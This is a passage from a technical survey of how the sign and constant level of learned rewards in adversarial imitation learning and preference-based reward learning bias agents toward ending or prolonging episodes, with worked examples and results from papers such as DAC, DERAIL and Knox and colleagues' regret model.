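| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with $D$, so they rank any two single steps in the same order, but their levels differ. The positive form exceeds the negative one by at least 1.39 on every step. Late in successful training, $D$ is near 0.5 and the gap is almost exactly 1.39, so the two forms differ by a nearly constant amount.

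*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) explains that each formula corresponds to a different measure of the gap between how often the expert and the agent visit each state and action. The theory defines those frequencies over an endless run, but in practice episodes end, and most implementations silently count the time afterwards as worth 0.

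Under $-\log(1-D)$, continuing always earns more than the reward of 0 that follows the end of an episode, so the agent has a survival bias. Under $\log D$, continuing always earns less, which gives a termination bias. The AIRL form can produce either bias. Its early rewards are mostly negative because an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that agents commonly learn to finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

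### A loop that pays more than the goal

Kostrikov and colleagues show the survival bias in an environment with three states: $s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal $g$. The expert moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. Another policy makes one detour, from $s_2$ back to $s_1$, before it finishes. Writing $r_{12}$ for the reward of moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and so on, the two returns are

$$R_{\text{expert}} = r_{12} + \gamma r_{2g}, \qquad R_{\text{loop}} = r_{12} + \gamma r_{21} + \gamma^2 r_{12} + \gamma^3 r_{2g} .$$

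The expert never moves back, so a well-trained discriminator gives that step a $D$ near 0, and $-\log(1-D)$ makes $r_{21}$ about 0. The expert's path then has the higher return only if

$$r_{12} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_{2g} .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the fraction is about 0.02, so the move to the goal would have to be worth 50 times as much as the move before it.

Half of the expert's moves go from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and half go to the goal. Half of the looping agent's moves go from $s_1$ to $s_2$, a quarter go to the goal, and a quarter go back to $s_1$. The best discriminator outputs the expert's share of a move divided by the sum of both shares, which is 0.5 for the move to $s_2$ and 2/3 for the move to the goal. The rewards are therefore $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$ and $-\ln(1/3) \approx 1.099$. With these rewards, the detour returns 2.44, more than the 1.78 from the expert's path. The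 paper gives the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms, but changing the base multiplies every reward by the same number, so the detour still returns more.

A single detour stops increasing the return only when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.73, far below the values normally used. As training goes on, the discriminator raises the reward for the final move, because an agent that never finishes makes that move look more and more like the expert's alone. But an agent in $s_2$ that loops forever collects a discounted total of about 34.5, and the reward for the final move would exceed that only if $D$ for that move came within about $10^{-15}$ of 1.

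*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives a similar result for paths of any length. The result assumes an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent can then copy the expert until the last step and alternate between wrong and right actions from there on. This beats finishing whenever $\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma^2$ (any $\gamma$ above about 0.62).

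### Hopper without demonstrations

The same bias helps in tasks where the agent mainly has to stay alive. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did. They used no demonstrations, but on Hopper the agent still reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning.

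A Hopper that stands still earns a return of about 1,000, so a return of that size is no evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from its expert.

The researchers then tried tasks where speed matters. A simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach a given block in as few frames as possible, or push one block until it lay next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$ and no special treatment of the episode's end, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the method the paper proposes, learned the tasks quickly from the same kind of noisy human data.

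The AIRL reward also needed the treatment. Without it, the formula penalized ordinary steps, and the agent could avoid those penalties by ending the episode.

### A learned reward for the time after the end

DAC removes the silent 0 and lets the discriminator judge the end of an episode like everything else. It works as follows.

1. When an episode terminates, the program adds an absorbing state to the record, followed by a transition from that state to itself. It does this for the expert's episodes as well as the agent's. An episode that merely runs out of time gets no such state.
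2. The program marks the absorbing state with an extra input, which is 1 there and 0 in every ordinary state. All the other inputs are 0 in the absorbing state.
3. The discriminator trains on these transitions together with the rest, and so produces a value of $D$ for the absorbing state.
4. The reward formula turns that value into a reward $r_a$, as it does for any other step.
5. The return from the last real step onwards becomes

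$$r(s_T, a_T) + \gamma r_a + \gamma^2 r_a + \dots = r(s_T, a_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma} .$$

Kostrikov and colleagues found that inserting the closed formula directly was much less stable than learning the value by bootstrapping.

In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state, as it should when the agent and expert both end up there for good. Under $-\log(1-D)$, the agent then receives a reward of 0.693 per step in the absorbing state forever. The expert's path now returns 69.7 and the detour 69.0, because the detour takes two steps that the agent could have taken in the absorbing state. The reward is still positive everywhere, but the agent now also receives a positive reward after finishing. Adding a constant to every reward, including $r_a$, no longer affects the ranking, as in any task that never ends.

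The Kuka comparison may overstate the effect of the absorbing state alone. DAC's published pseudocode computes rewards with the AIRL formula, which can give positive or negative values, so the failing and successful agents may also have differed in their reward formula.

Jena and colleagues also object that DAC requires changing the environment, which is impossible if the user can only call it from outside. Another objection is that DAC uses one absorbing state for all endings. If an episode ends when the agent either reaches the goal or falls into lava, both endings lead to the same $r_a$, and the two outcomes differ only in the steps before the end. When $r_a$ is high because the expert always finishes, the agent has a strong incentive to end the episode either way.

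### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues' own remedy is to use the AIRL formula as the reward in GAIL and leave the environment unchanged. They call such a reward neutral because it can be positive or negative. Their argument again assumes an idealised discriminator, which now gives $+R$ for the expert's action and $-R$ for any other. Each wrong step in a loop cancels a right one, so looping never yields a higher return than finishing, at any discount factor. Ending early by a wrong action turns a $+R$ into a $-R$, so that doesn't increase the return either.

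The experiments to test this used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only success ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one, and the episode ends as soon as the blue one opens. DistShift has lava. Each entry in the table is the success rate over 60 test episodes from three training runs.

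| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| $\log 0.5$ on every step, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents given the positive reward ran every episode to the time limit. An agent given a constant penalty and no demonstrations solved Empty perfectly and DistShift two times in three. In GoToDoor, this agent tended to open the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time.

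The neutral reward scores best in every task, but three runs are too few to be confident of its lead over $\log D$ in any single task. The DAC figures come from the researchers' own version, which uses PPO instead of the TD3 used by Kostrikov and colleagues, so they are a weaker test of the original method.

All five tasks favour agents that finish. On tasks that favour survival, the neutral reward did badly. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight formulas on six control tasks, using GAIL with PPO and five expert trajectories. They scaled the scores so that the expert's level is about 1:

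| Task | Can failure end the episode? | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ant | Yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | No | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The choice of reward formula hardly matters in HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has the same length, but it almost entirely determines the results in the other four environments.

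Wang and Li's tasks can't support their conclusion that survival bias may be less widespread than people think. They base it on the positive formula doing well on every task, but each task either rewards staying alive or has a fixed length, so a survival bias could only help or have no effect.

The neutral reward's failure on Hopper shows that Jena and colleagues' argument, which compares finished policies under a perfect discriminator, leaves out the early stages of training. If an agent takes the expert's action with probability $q$, its average reward per step is $(2q-1)R$, which is negative when $q < 1/2$. An agent early in training is then better off falling over at once, but if it does, it never gets the practice it needs to improve. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward worked well with TD3 and poorly with PPO, while $\log D$ failed with both.

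Comparing the reward $D$ with another of the formulas, $e^D$, comes close to a direct test of a constant shift. $D$ lies between 0 and 1 and $e^D$ between 1 and 2.7, so $e^D$ is roughly $D$ stretched, with 1 added. On Hopper, the score fell from 1.01 with $D$ to 0.56 with $e^D$, and on Walker2d it fell from 1.08 to 0.24. On HalfCheetah, both scored about 1.1. Wang and Li suspect that a guaranteed reward of at least 1 harms early training, much as the oversized survival bonus did in Reda and colleagues' walking experiments.

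### EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−

In realistic tasks, it is hard to tell a biased reward from a weak algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces a set of tiny diagnostic tasks, two of which isolate termination. Both have the same three states. From the first, the agent always moves to the second, and from there it can go back or move to a terminal state. An episode lasts at most 10 steps. In EarlyTerm+, every state is worth +1, so the agent should alternate between the first two states until the step limit. In EarlyTerm−, every state is worth −1, so the agent should move to the terminal state as soon as it can. The two reward functions differ by a constant of 2.

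The researchers ran three public implementations of GAIL, each with 15 random seeds and demonstrations from an optimal expert. The versions from the libraries imitation and Stable Baselines matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version by Justin Fu, one of AIRL's inventors, did the reverse. Anyone who compared them only on Hopper could have mistaken the effect of the reward's sign for a difference in the quality of the implementations.

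DERAIL also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. On these two tasks, it scored anywhere from random to expert level, depending on the seed. The clips were all the same length, so they had the same true reward and comparing them gave no information. The learned reward therefore kept whatever sign its random initial weights had given it.

### Choosing the sign on purpose

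Recent work mostly treats the level of a learned reward as something to set by hand. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, improved pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robot arms. They first train a small policy $\pi$ to copy demonstrations and then use

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\,\bigl(\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid s)\bigr)$$

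as the reward, where $p$ is a uniform distribution over actions and $\alpha$ is a scale. Actions that the expert would take get a positive reward. Success ends the episode, so an agent that did everything right would lose reward by completing the task. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the largest reward found in the demonstrations and clip whatever is still above zero.

With this reward, the success rate at threading, a precise insertion task, rose from 14% to 92%. Four of the six simulated tasks ended at 92% or higher. No run omitted the subtraction, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed. The subtraction deliberately biases the agent toward ending the episode, which suits these tasks because the absorbing state stands only for success. If dropping the object also ended the episode, the agent would have the same incentive to end it by failing as in the worlds with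 lava.

Simulated traffic needs the opposite correction because its episodes end early when a car crashes or leaves the road. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, train drivers with AIRL on recorded traffic. Their discriminator usually classifies simulated driving correctly, so the average reward is negative and cars learn to crash early. Earlier work by the same group added 5 to every reward, but the right constant depends on the discriminator. A more accurate discriminator gives lower rewards, so its drivers have less reason to avoid crashing. A comparison between two discriminators therefore partly measures how strongly each happens to encourage survival.

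Their solution is to recompute the constant in every round of training:

$$c(n) = \tilde r_{\text{target}} - \tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n),$$

where $\tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n)$ is the average reward of the simulated drivers in round $n$. The average reward after the shift is then always the chosen target. For an older driving model, this cut the collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. The distance between simulated and recorded positions after ten seconds shrank slightly on the first dataset, from 7.86 to 7.79 metres, and grew on the second, from 8.51 to 9.05.

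Konstantinidis and colleagues say the older constant encourages survival without changing which behaviour is best according to the discriminator. That would be true if all episodes had the same length, but here they don't, and the paper's tests of different targets suggest that behaviour does change. Raising the target made driving safer throughout, but on the first dataset, targets above 9 also took the cars further from where the real drivers had gone. A target of 9 is already a large bonus, since AIRL's formula gives only 4.6 when $D$ is 0.99, and the researchers chose 33 for the second dataset.

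### Bias and information leak

The corrections so far deal with bias from the algorithm, whose formula favours long or short episodes before it receives any data. An information leak comes from the environment's termination rule. Whoever wrote that rule knew what counts as success or failure, so an algorithm that is supposed to learn the goal from demonstrations can infer part of it from the rule.

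The documentation of imitation, the open-source library that supplied one of the GAIL versions in DERAIL, illustrates this with two standard tasks. CartPole, a pole-balancing task, gives +1 per step. MountainCar gives −1 per step until an underpowered car reaches the top of a hill, which ends the episode. An algorithm can therefore solve either task with a constant reward, as long as it learns the right sign, positive for CartPole and negative for MountainCar. Success on these tasks predicts very little about performance on tasks whose endings are less informative.

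DAC doesn't stop episode endings from leaking information about the reward. Suppose the discriminator's only input is the flag for the absorbing state. In CartPole, the expert keeps the pole up until the time limit, so its recordings contain no absorbing state, while the agent's failures do. The discriminator learns a low $D$ for that state, $r_a$ becomes negative, and the agent delays the end as long as possible. In MountainCar, the expert's recordings end in the absorbing state and the beginner's don't, so $r_a$ becomes positive and the agent heads for the top. The discriminator rewards the right behavior in both tasks without any information about the pole or the hill. With the bias corrected, the algorithm learns from data whether ending the episode is good, instead of having the answer built in. The documentation notes that all algorithms can then exploit the leak equally well. For this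 reason, the library blocks training such methods on episodes of varying length by default.

In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) describes the absorbing state as plugging the leak, but the flag-only discriminator is a counterexample. Her experiment still shows how much an agent can learn from the leak alone. She removed the expert's half of the discriminator's training objective, so the network learned to output the same negative reward for every input. Agents trained on this reward learned several grid and 3D navigation tasks from images alone, while the ordinary method failed despite having demonstrations. Dsouza suggests that trying to match the expert interfered with the leaked signal. Her approach failed in a world where lava also ends the episode. It also failed with constant rewards that she picked by hand, for reasons she couldn't determine, so a usable sign does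 not guarantee that training succeeds.

It is hard to say how much of a published score comes from the leak unless someone removes the leak. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for new formulas that turn $D$ into a reward. They fixed episodes at 1,000 steps in Hopper and the other simulated-body tasks, but let the length vary in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because fixing it "significantly degraded performance". Some of the lost performance may have come from the leak, though steps played after a game is over could also have diluted the training data. They ran the search on one of these games, a version of Space Invaders, where the best existing formula was the one that is always positive.

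## Learning rewards from human preferences between clips

People can often recognise a behaviour that they couldn't demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. A program can learn a reward function for such a behaviour from people's choices between pairs of short clips. The two clips nearly always have the same length, so adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, and the choices contain no information about that constant. If episodes can end early, the constant can determine whether the agent tries to end them or prolong them.

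### From choices to rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for most later work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While the agent trains on the current estimate of the reward, $\hat r$, the program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and asks a person to choose between them. It also keeps fitting $\hat r$, a neural network, to all the choices so far. The clips last one to two seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks.

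Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of $\hat r$ over the two clips, without discounting. The probability that the person picks clip 1 is then a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}} .$$

If two clips have equal reward sums, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the clip with the higher sum to 73%, and a lead of 4 raises it to 98%. Training minimises the sum of $-\log P$ over people's choices, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the clip they chose. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Adding 100 points to every player's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, and the overall level of the learned rewards is undetermined for the same reason.

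The same thing happens here. If we add $c$ to the reward of every step and both clips have $k$ steps, then

$$(R_1 + ck) - (R_2 + ck) = R_1 - R_2 .$$

When all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes neither the choice probabilities nor the training loss, so the choices can't reveal $c$ however many people make. If the clips had different lengths, $k_1$ and $k_2$, the difference between their total rewards would include a term $c\,(k_1-k_2)$, and the choices could reveal $c$.

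In the delivery game from the first section, a van receives 50 for a delivery, −50 for hitting a sheep and −1 for an ordinary step. Comparisons between clips of equal length can show that a delivery is worth 51 more than an ordinary step and that an ordinary step is worth 49 more than a collision. All three reward functions below fit these differences, but they lead the van to drive differently when returns are undiscounted.

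| Shift | Ordinary step | Delivery | Sheep | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 50 | −50 | Delivers |
| +2 | 1 | 52 | −48 | Drives around forever |
| −20 | −21 | 30 | −70 | Hits an adjacent sheep if the destination is six or more steps away |

The choices don't determine which of these functions a program learns. In the diagnostic tasks of Freire and colleagues, that depended on the network's random initial weights.

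### How Christiano and colleagues removed the endings

Christiano and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent can learn from human choices alone, so they did not let episodes vary in length. This removed the information leak described in the previous section, which they called a "subtle source of supervision".

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced each termination rule in the robot tasks with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. The episode therefore continues after the Hopper robot falls, and the agent has to learn from the comparisons that falling is bad. The instructions for Hopper told raters to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by the centre's height. In the Atari games, the program still reset each finished game, but it hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so the agent experienced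 one continuous episode.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks, although the researchers ran each task only once with human raters. They also taught Hopper to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

Removing the episode endings also made the missing constant in the reward harmless, though Christiano and colleagues did not give this as a reason. In 2022, Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had justified fixed horizons this way, though the practice was common. The imitation library blocks variable-length episodes by default, including in preference learning, and its documentation cites the 2017 paper's argument about supervision.

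#### What a mean of zero does

The program still needed some level for the reward. Christiano and colleagues normalised $\hat r$ to have a mean of zero, which they said suited their problem because the "position of the rewards is underdetermined". This amounts to choosing the shift $c = -\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average of $\hat r$ over the sample the program uses.

That choice would matter if episodes could end early. Suppose a beginner in the delivery game hits a sheep on every tenth step. Its average reward is $(9 \times (-1) - 50)/10 = -5.9$, so after normalisation an ordinary step gives +4.9 and a delivery 55.9. At $\gamma = 0.99$, driving around forever is worth 490, so the agent learns to avoid deliveries as well as sheep. An agent that delivers on every tenth step has an average of 4.1, so an ordinary step gives −5.1 and the agent learns to hurry. The same fitted function can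 thus encourage the agent to end an episode or to avoid ending it, depending on how well the agent was doing when the program computed the average. The driving simulation of Konstantinidis and colleagues recomputes a constant in much the same way, but with a target that the researchers choose.

Atari raters were told to treat a clip that showed only the time after the player's death as "purely average play". This happens to fit normalising rewards to a mean of zero, because average play then has a reward of about 0, which is also the usual value for the time after an episode ends.

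Later papers set the reward level in other ways, for example by restricting the network's output to between −1 and 1 or by penalising large values. Knox and colleagues object that these papers don't discuss the assumptions about desired behaviour that their choice involves.

### Regret instead of reward

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if an infinite set of choices generated by it, covering every possible pair of clips of a given length, is enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They proved that the logistic model of summed rewards is not guaranteed to be identifiable when trajectories from some state can have different lengths. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can then change the optimal policies, but it never changes the choices because it cancels between clips of equal length. The result holds whether or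 not people's choices include random errors.

Their alternative assumes that people judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the best available after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a clip is the total shortfall of its actions:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr] .$$

A clip's regret is zero if every action is optimal and positive otherwise. The probability of preferring clip 1 is again a logistic function, now of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's. If transitions are deterministic, a clip's regret also equals $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - (R + V^*(s_{\text{end}}))$, where $R$ is the clip's total reward, so collecting more reward or ending in a state with a higher optimal value lowers the regret.

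Suppose a maze gives a reward of −1 per step, and one two-step clip shows the agent walking towards the goal while another shows it walking away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the original model predicts an even split. Walking away has a regret of 4, because each wrong step wastes one move and requires another to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

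#### Why a shift changes regret

Adding a constant to the reward changes regret because regret depends on what could happen after the clip, including how long the episode could last. For example, an agent might be one step from the goal of the maze, with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Reward per step | Regret of entering the goal | Regret of stepping away |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.97 |
| +1 | 99 | 0 |

With +1 per step, entering the goal yields 1, while walking forever is worth 100, so a person who prefers to see the agent enter the goal has ruled out the second reward function. If every episode had the same length, the shift would raise $V^*$ and $Q^*$ equally and leave the regret unchanged, but it wouldn't affect the best behaviour either.

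Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The clips ranked highest are those with zero regret, which are exactly the clips made up of optimal actions, so the top of the ranking shows every optimal action in every state. Regret is difficult to compute during learning because it depends on the optimal policy for the reward function being learned, and that policy changes with every adjustment. The researchers approximated it from a set of policies they had computed beforehand.

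#### What the model assumes about people

The regret model assumes that people can tell optimal actions from suboptimal ones, which becomes less plausible as tasks get harder. It also assumes that they ignore luck. Someone who judges by outcomes may prefer a clip in which a foolish gamble succeeds, while the model predicts that they will prefer a clip of a sensible decision.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add that people must have correct beliefs about the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left leads to the right-hand side, and so prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. A program that knows the real layout and trusts the person's judgement will infer a large reward on the left. The original model avoids this problem only because it assumes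 that people never think about what comes after the clip.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To test the two models on real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers taught participants the delivery game with rewards expressed in dollars, then asked each to judge 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They dropped 58 of the 143 participants for doing poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at some point, hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

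They then scored each model by its average loss on choices it had not been fitted to, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. The original model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. This gain is consistent but modest, equivalent to raising the typical probability assigned to a person's choice from about 54% to 56%. A more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the summed reward and the value of the final state, scored 0.55. Its weight on the final state was almost the same as its weight on the summed reward (0.94 to 1), and its weight on the starting state was about half as large. People in this game did consider what would happen next, but not quite in the way the regret model assumes.

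The researchers also ran a test without people. They generated 100 random grid worlds, used each model to generate artificial choices, and then used the same model to learn a reward function from those choices. They counted the resulting policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 1. From 30 choices, the regret model produced near-optimal policies in 83 worlds and the original model in 73. From 3,000 choices, the counts were 96 and 91. These figures measure how well each model works if people behave exactly as it assumes, so they aren't evidence of how people actually behave.

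#### The pairs that made the original model work

The original model's respectable results depended on pairs whose clips had different numbers of steps before an ending. The researchers had first collected 1,437 choices between pairs in which both clips had the same number. Trained on these, the regret model scored 0.999 and the original model scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. A likely explanation is that the van avoided every ending, since driving endlessly on plain road gives a discounted return of about −1,000 at the discount factor of 0.999 used for scoring.

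They then collected a second batch, which included clips where the episode ended early. To make these, they took clips in which the episode ended at the last step, dropped the first one or two steps, and added the same number of steps in the absorbing state. With both batches, the two models reached near-optimal scores from any training set of about 180 choices or more. Removing only the pairs with early endings returned the scores to exactly 0.999 and −12.7.

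To see why so few pairs could have such a large effect, let $x$ be the learned reward for an ordinary step and $g$ the reward for a delivery, and fix the reward in the absorbing state at 0.

$$\underbrace{(x + x + g)}_{\text{original clip}} - \underbrace{(x + g + 0)}_{\text{one step earlier}} = x$$

The predicted choice now depends on the level of the reward. Although both clips nominally have three steps, they have different numbers of steps before the end, so the constant no longer cancels. If $x = -1$, the model predicts that 27% of people will prefer the slower delivery, and if $x = +1$, it predicts 73%.

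Discriminator-Actor-Critic, in the previous section, learns a reward for the absorbing state from demonstrations. Knox and colleagues fix that reward at 0 and learn all the others relative to it. They call this remedy imperfect because people may value the time after an ending, for example if a van that has finished one delivery can start another. If people value every step after an ending at the same amount $v$, fixing the reward at 0 does little harm, because every learned reward is lower by $v$, which correctly accounts for the free time lost by taking longer. But a single absorbing state can't represent people's views if they think the time after a delivery is worth more than the time after a crash.

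An anchor at 0 also doesn't always supply enough information. Suppose an agent can leave a room at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour for −1 per step. The detour is better, but at −6 per step it would be worse. If people compare single steps and never make mistakes, they make the same choices in both cases, preferring an absorbing step to a detour step and a detour step to the direct exit. Knox and colleagues construct examples of this kind for clips of any fixed length. Random errors help because people choose inconsistently between options they find close, so the size of the gap can be estimated from how often they choose each one.

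The original model also improved strongly with clip length when trained on its own error-free choices, and with 20-step clips it did about as well as the regret model. Some of this improvement may again be due to episode endings, since an agent taking random actions is more likely to reach one in 20 steps than in fewer.

### When people choose by regret and the program assumes reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, examines what happens if people choose by regret but the program still uses the original model. The program then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the negative of regret, and treats it as a reward.

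An exact $A^*$ would work well as a reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so an agent that always takes the best action gets the highest possible return, 0, from any state. Finishing and continuing are equally attractive as long as both are optimal. But the learned version has an arbitrary constant added to it. If the best action in each state has a learned advantage of 0.05 instead of 0, an agent that loops forever gets a return of 50 at a discount factor of 0.999, while an agent that finishes gets almost nothing.

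The remedy is again an absorbing state with a reward of 0, as in the first section, and here it requires including clips that continue into that state. The correct advantage for steps in the absorbing state is also 0, because nothing is left to decide. A person who chooses by regret is indifferent between an optimal move and one of these steps, and the program can fit that indifference only if it also gives the optimal move a value near 0.

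The researchers tested this in 30 random grid worlds with artificial choices between three-step clips. In one condition, an episode could end partway through a clip, which then continued in the absorbing state; in the other, the program rejected such clips and drew new ones. With absorbing steps, the highest learned value in each state was significantly closer to 0 at every training set size, though not exactly 0. According to the main text and an appendix, agents that used the learned function as a reward did poorly without absorbing steps and much better with them. A caption attributes the improvement to a different method, which takes the action with the highest learned value in each state. That is probably a labelling error, because adding the same constant to every action's value can't change which action has the highest.

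The paper also traces the remaining failures to loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. Without discounting, an agent never finishes if some loop has a positive total reward, and it always finishes if all loops have negative totals. The researchers compared the two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 training runs on 90 small worlds, including 30 in which the best policy never ends the episode. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which method would do better. Nobody has worked out what determines that sign. The paper warns that learning often introduces an arbitrary bias for or against termination, even when the data include absorbing steps.

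Taking the action with the highest value under the learned function avoids the problem and the need to train an agent on that function. But this relies on people choosing by regret. If they choose by summed reward instead, the highest-valued action in a state is only the one with the best immediate reward, and the agent becomes short-sighted.

### Clip lengths since 2024

Comparing clips of equal length is still the norm. *PAWS* (2026) learns an advantage function from fixed-length segments, on the grounds that people find long trajectories hard to compare reliably. *SP3O* (2026) also uses segments of one length. Its preference model falls between those based on summed reward and those based on regret, and it adds a value for the last state and action to account for the reward expected after the clip ends.

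Another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices match whichever model the program assumes. Choices closely matched the intended model when people were shown each clip's summed reward or regret, and also when they were trained to judge by it. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to apply their training in a new domain didn't conform to one of the models, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. The method can make the original model describe people better, but it can't recover the constant, because even someone who followed the model perfectly would give the same answers whatever its value, as long as both clips had the same number of steps before an ending.

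Marklund and Van Roy define a model that also covers clips of different lengths. The score of a clip with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The program learns $r$ and $V$ together. In the treasure example, it can attribute the choice of the left-hand clip to a mistaken $V$ and still learn that the reward lies with the treasure. A constant added to $r$ now contributes $cT$ to the score, so comparisons between long and short clips contain information about it.

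Their proof constructs a suitable reward by subtracting a constant, the long-run average reward of the future that the person imagines. The proof requires this imagined future to settle into the same pattern from every starting point. In a task with a single absorbing state, that can happen only if the person expects every episode to end there eventually. The long-run average then equals the absorbing state's reward, so subtracting it sets that state's reward to 0, the value Knox and colleagues assigned by hand. The proof doesn't cover a task in which deliveries and crashes lead to separate absorbing states, because the long-run pattern would then depend on how the episode ended.

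## Atari games: what the end of an episode reveals

Christiano and colleagues hid lost lives and game endings from their Atari agents so that the agents learned only from human choices. A year later, researchers studying curiosity hid the endings too, because an agent can score well in some Atari games just by staying alive. In these games, a new reward function may score well because of the rule that ends the episode. That rule also affects how published scores compare with each other and with human records.

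### Game over, a lost life or a time cap

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the standard software for these experiments, which connects learning programs to Atari 2600 games. The reward at each step is the number of points the agent has just scored, and researchers usually report the undiscounted total for an episode.

An episode normally ends when the game is over, often because the player has lost the last of several lives. Experimenters can also end it at every lost life or after a set playing time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how this choice has varied. The first Atari benchmarks ended episodes only at game over. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the 2015 algorithm that reached human-level play in many of the games, ended training episodes at each lost life but played whole games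 when tested.

Whether a lost life ends the episode affects how much discounted reward the agent loses with it. Suppose an agent scores 0.1 points per step on average, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent's remaining lives will last another 1,000 steps. If a lost life ends the episode, the agent loses 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points of discounted reward. If the game goes on, the agent loses only what it could have scored after those 1,000 steps, which is at most $10 \times 0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.0004 points. It then has almost no reason to protect any life except the last.

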